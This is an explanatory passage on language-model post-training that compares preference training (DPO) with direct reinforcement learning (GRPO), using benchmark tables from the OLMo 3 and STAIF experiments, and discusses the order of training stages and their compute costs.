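| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitating the chosen answers lowered the score on all ten tests. The team suspects that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already imitated. But Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same tests, so the model wasn't learning from two weak models. The result does show that the model learned something from the contrast that it did not learn from the chosen answers alone.

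For the version of OLMo 3 that answers without a long reasoning stage, the team also varied the difference in quality between the two answers in each pair. When a GPT judge compared answers from uniformly strong models, DPO brought the average of nine tests to 55.4. Including answers from weak models raised it to 56.3, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Pairs based on model size did about as well, at 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4. Chat quality stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

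Direct RL also learns from contrast, but GRPO normally compares the policy's own answers, whereas these pairs contrast two answers that other models wrote.

### Direct RL with and without the preference stage

Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of direct RL on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, once straight after imitation and once after DPO:

| Training after imitation | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
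|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Direct RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then direct RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Using both stages gave the best average, and the gains from the two stages mostly added together. Direct RL added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points after it. Models trained with DPO led those trained without it by 2.6 points before direct RL and 2.2 points after. The team describes DPO as making direct RL more effective, which these averages don't show.

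The 2.2-point lead is probably more than test noise, although each figure comes from one evaluation of one trained model. About a third of the lead comes from GPQA, a set of hard science questions and the noisiest of the tests. The DPO runs also had extra information, because their pairs contained answers from Qwen3 32B, so the comparison can't show whether pairs built from the verifier's own results would have helped.

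In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO also reached higher final scores on both instruction-following tests when it started from a model trained with DPO on general preferences.

### Why developers keep the preference stage

One reason is that direct RL needs some correct answers to reinforce, and DPO can make them more common. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model without long reasoning scored 7.2% after imitation training and 20.4% after DPO. If the model succeeded at those rates on every training problem, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of eight would rise from 45% to 84%. Direct RL then raised the AIME score to 32.5%.

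DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the reasoning model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it seems to have widened the range of problems that direct RL could work on. But direct RL can improve a model without a preference stage. Ettinger and colleagues also ran it on the base model, with neither imitation nor DPO first, and the model's competition scores rose sharply within a few hundred steps.

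The preference stage can also prepare the policy for direct RL in ways that its test scores don't show. For the model without long reasoning, the team limited the length difference between chosen and rejected chat answers to 100 tokens. This made the DPO model more concise and lowered its mathematics scores, yet direct RL took it further than a wordier model that had started with higher scores. The team guesses that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during direct RL.

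Training on pairs can also improve qualities that no verifier checks, such as tone or helpfulness, but later training can undo the gains. When the team extended direct RL on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps, IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1, its score before DPO. It fell even though the RL stage included chat prompts scored by a language-model judge. On the smaller reasoning model, the chat gain from DPO survived a shorter RL stage. Developers can also use a judge to reward such qualities directly, without pairs.

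The simplest reason is that DPO takes less compute. A DPO run on the 32-billion-parameter model took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first RL stage took about five days on what appears to have been 224 GPUs, or roughly 27,000 GPU-hours, including at least a day lost to instability. Most of the RL compute was used to generate answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. DPO avoided this by using stored answers, which direct RL could also do.

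### Dividing the constraints between the stages

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a preference training stage for soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, and a GRPO stage for hard constraints that a program can check, such as valid JSON. Its 31,000 instructions averaged 7.8 constraints each.

Each chosen answer responded to the full instruction. Three rejected answers responded to versions with half the soft constraints removed, all of them removed, or all of them reversed. The loss extends DPO to one chosen answer and several rejected ones. The chosen answer had to pass a verifier's checks for hard constraints, but the rejected answers were written to miss the soft constraints, not to fail those checks, so the pairs were not simply a verifiable reward converted into preferences. GRPO's reward was the share of hard constraints met.

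The table gives the share of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Preferences on soft constraints | 79.4% | 38.4% |
| Direct RL on hard constraints | 80.2% | 37.8% |
| Both of these stages (STAIF) | 87.0% | 44.2% |
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1% | 36.9% |
| Direct RL on all constraints | 81.6% | 41.3% |
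| DPO, then direct RL, both on all constraints | 84.5% | 41.1% |

Adding the preference stage before direct RL on hard constraints raised the two scores by 6.8 and 6.4 points. A Tülu 3 model previously trained only by imitation gained 5.3 and 8.1 points from the same addition. The size of the gain from training on soft constraints is surprising, because both tests contain only constraints that a program can check. Part of the gain may come from the chosen answers, which were written by GPT-4.1 and another large model, Doubao 1.8, and had passed the checks.

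The last three rows are more relevant to converting a verifiable signal into preference pairs, because their preference stage also covers the hard constraints. Adding DPO before direct RL raised IFEval by 2.9 points but left IFBench almost unchanged. Hong and colleagues conclude that separating the two kinds of constraint works better than training on both kinds in both stages. Separating them scored 3.1 points higher on IFBench, or about nine of 300 prompts, and each result comes from a single run.

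### Other orders, and what closed laboratories disclose

Some recipes run direct RL before DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5 8B as imitation, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. *KwaiSQL*, the database-query system described earlier, also used GRPO before DPO. Direct RL can lower chat quality, as it did in the longer OLMo 3 run. Training on preferences last might restore that quality, but it could also undo gains on checkable constraints. None of these recipes includes a fair test, which would run the same two stages in both orders from one starting model.

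The leading closed laboratories don't disclose enough to show which order they use. Liu and colleagues say the training data and methods behind models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remain opaque. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. So outsiders can't tell whether the strongest models train on preference pairs at all, or whether a verifier labels any of them.
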